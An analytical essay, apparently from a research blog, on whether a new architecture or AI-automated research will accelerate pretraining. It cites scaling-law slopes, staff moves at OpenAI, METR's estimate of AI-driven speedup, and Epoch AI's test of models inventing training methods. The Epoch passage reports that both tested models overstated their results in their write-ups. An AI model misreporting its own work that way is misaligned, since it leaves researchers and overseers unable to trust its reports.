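Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has bet that there is an undiscovered architecture that will improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's gain over the LSTM at a factor of 8 to 10, while Gundlach and colleagues estimated a factor of 352 at the budgets typical of 2023.

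Nothing published since comes near either figure. Kimi Linear, one of the better recent results, lowered perplexity by about 2%. By the same Muon curve, getting that improvement from more training alone would take about 1.26 times the computation. The hybrid models that developers have since adopted save a lot of memory and time on long texts, but Altman has a different kind of gain in mind.

Small gains in small tests are only weak evidence against the bet, though. The transformer's advantage lay mainly in its slope: in the fits by Gundlach and colleagues, its loss fell towards the floor as C^−0.093 and the LSTM's as C^−0.067. Imagine a new design that ties with the transformer at 10¹⁸ FLOP and has a slope steeper by the same margin, 0.119. To match a transformer trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, it would need:

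10¹⁸ × (10⁷)^(0.093/0.119) ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

That would make it 34 times as efficient in a large run, although it would have shown no advantage in a small laboratory's experiments. Most published tests compare designs at one or two sizes, so they could have missed a design like this.

In June 2026 Noam Shazeer moved to OpenAI to lead its research on architecture. Shazeer co-invented the transformer, and today's networks use much of his later work. He co-wrote the 2017 paper that brought sparse mixtures of experts to large language models, proposed sharing one set of keys and values among all of a layer's attention heads in 2019, and introduced SwiGLU in 2020. OpenAI clearly expects architecture research to produce gains. Shazeer's record would suit another round of refinements as well as a search for a replacement, and most of what he added made the transformer more efficient or slightly better.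 He also arrived after OpenAI's loss had begun to fall steeply, so he can't have started that fall.

Jerry Tworek, who helped lead the work on OpenAI's first reasoning models, had turned from reinforcement learning to new model designs by August 2026. In November 2025, Sutskever, who helped start the era of scaling, called for a return to research. He described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, when companies liked pretraining because they knew that more data and computation would give a better model. He thought this certainty was coming to an end.

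It is hard to know how much weight these moves deserve. Tworek and Sutskever know the existing methods as well as anyone, and both have chosen to look elsewhere. But someone who has left a giant laboratory can't outspend it, so they would naturally pursue a different idea whether or not the current methods are exhausted. Sutskever was speaking a few months before OpenAI's loss began to fall faster than at any time in its published record. He may be right about the longer run, but anyone who took him to mean that pretraining was nearly finished was wrong about 2026.

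Loss curves could settle the claim made by people who expect gains from a new architecture. If a design's loss fell more steeply than a well-tuned transformer's from 10²⁰ to 10²⁴ FLOP on the same text, that would be strong evidence for them. If several well-funded groups searched for two or three years and found only designs whose curves ran parallel to the transformer's, with slightly lower loss or slightly cheaper training, Altman's bet on a new architecture would look poor.

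### Research by machines

Pachocki thinks the pretraining advances may come from AI. He compares pretraining to mathematics, where models contributed little to open problems for a long time and then a great deal within months, and writes that we "could conceivably see a similar avalanche" in pretraining as soon as 2027. Huxiu reports that one researcher working on OpenAI's Astra traced a key insight to discussions with Codex, the company's coding agent, and that another said an algorithm began to work only after Codex suggested a change. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

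METR's study of Anthropic is the most careful outside evidence. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI is probably responsible for most of the difference. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop the rate from rising further. nostalgebraist instead attributes the speedup to large-scale reinforcement learning.

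Epoch AI tested the idea more directly in October 2026, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It asked models to invent a training method that worked as well as a recent human-designed one they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but did not fully solve the task.

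This is only one task, and the budget was small by a laboratory's standards. At the price Magic gave for its largest run, a few thousand dollars buys around 10²¹ FLOP. Both models also came out before Astra, so Pachocki could reply that Epoch AI had tested systems from before the threshold. A 2025 test in mathematics would also have shown very little. But the two newer models knew of the method, which should have made the task much easier, and they still fell short.

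A deeper weakness of the comparison with mathematics is that pretraining ideas are harder to check than proofs. A computer can check a proof conclusively in hours, but testing a pretraining idea requires training models, and results from small models can be misleading, as they may have been with attention residuals. At Magic's price, a run of 10²² FLOP costs about $27,000 and one of 10²⁴ FLOP about $2.7 million, so testing a thousand ideas would take many chips as well as many agents.

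OpenAI's own figures suggest such a limit. Grendel1209 (2026) points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that researchers' use of AI tokens has risen about 900% since July and that lines of code per person have risen with it, while the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as a reason to doubt that AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, since OpenAI's models aren't far behind and should have had a similar effect at OpenAI. The inference is a bit loose, because researchers might be running larger experiments or choosing them better, and either would speed up progress without raising the count. But one would expect the number of experiments to level off if researchers were limited by computation and no longer by writing code.

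Some kinds of pretraining research should be easier to automate than others. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's point that many past improvements in training data look like things an automated researcher could find by training small models on different selections of text and keeping whatever worked. These experiments take little compute and require no new theory. A new architecture whose advantage appears only at scale would be among the hardest improvements to find this way. If AI does bring a rapid series of pretraining gains, they may well start with data filters and learning-rate schedules and leave the architecture mostly unchanged.

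Epoch AI could repeat its test on a method published after the newest models finished training, with a budget closer to a laboratory researcher's. Pachocki's date of 2027 would be hard to defend if models with losses near 0.73 still recovered only a small fraction of the human gain. If they matched or exceeded the human gain, the sceptics would lose their best evidence, and the next step would be to check whether the method still worked at 10²⁴ FLOP.
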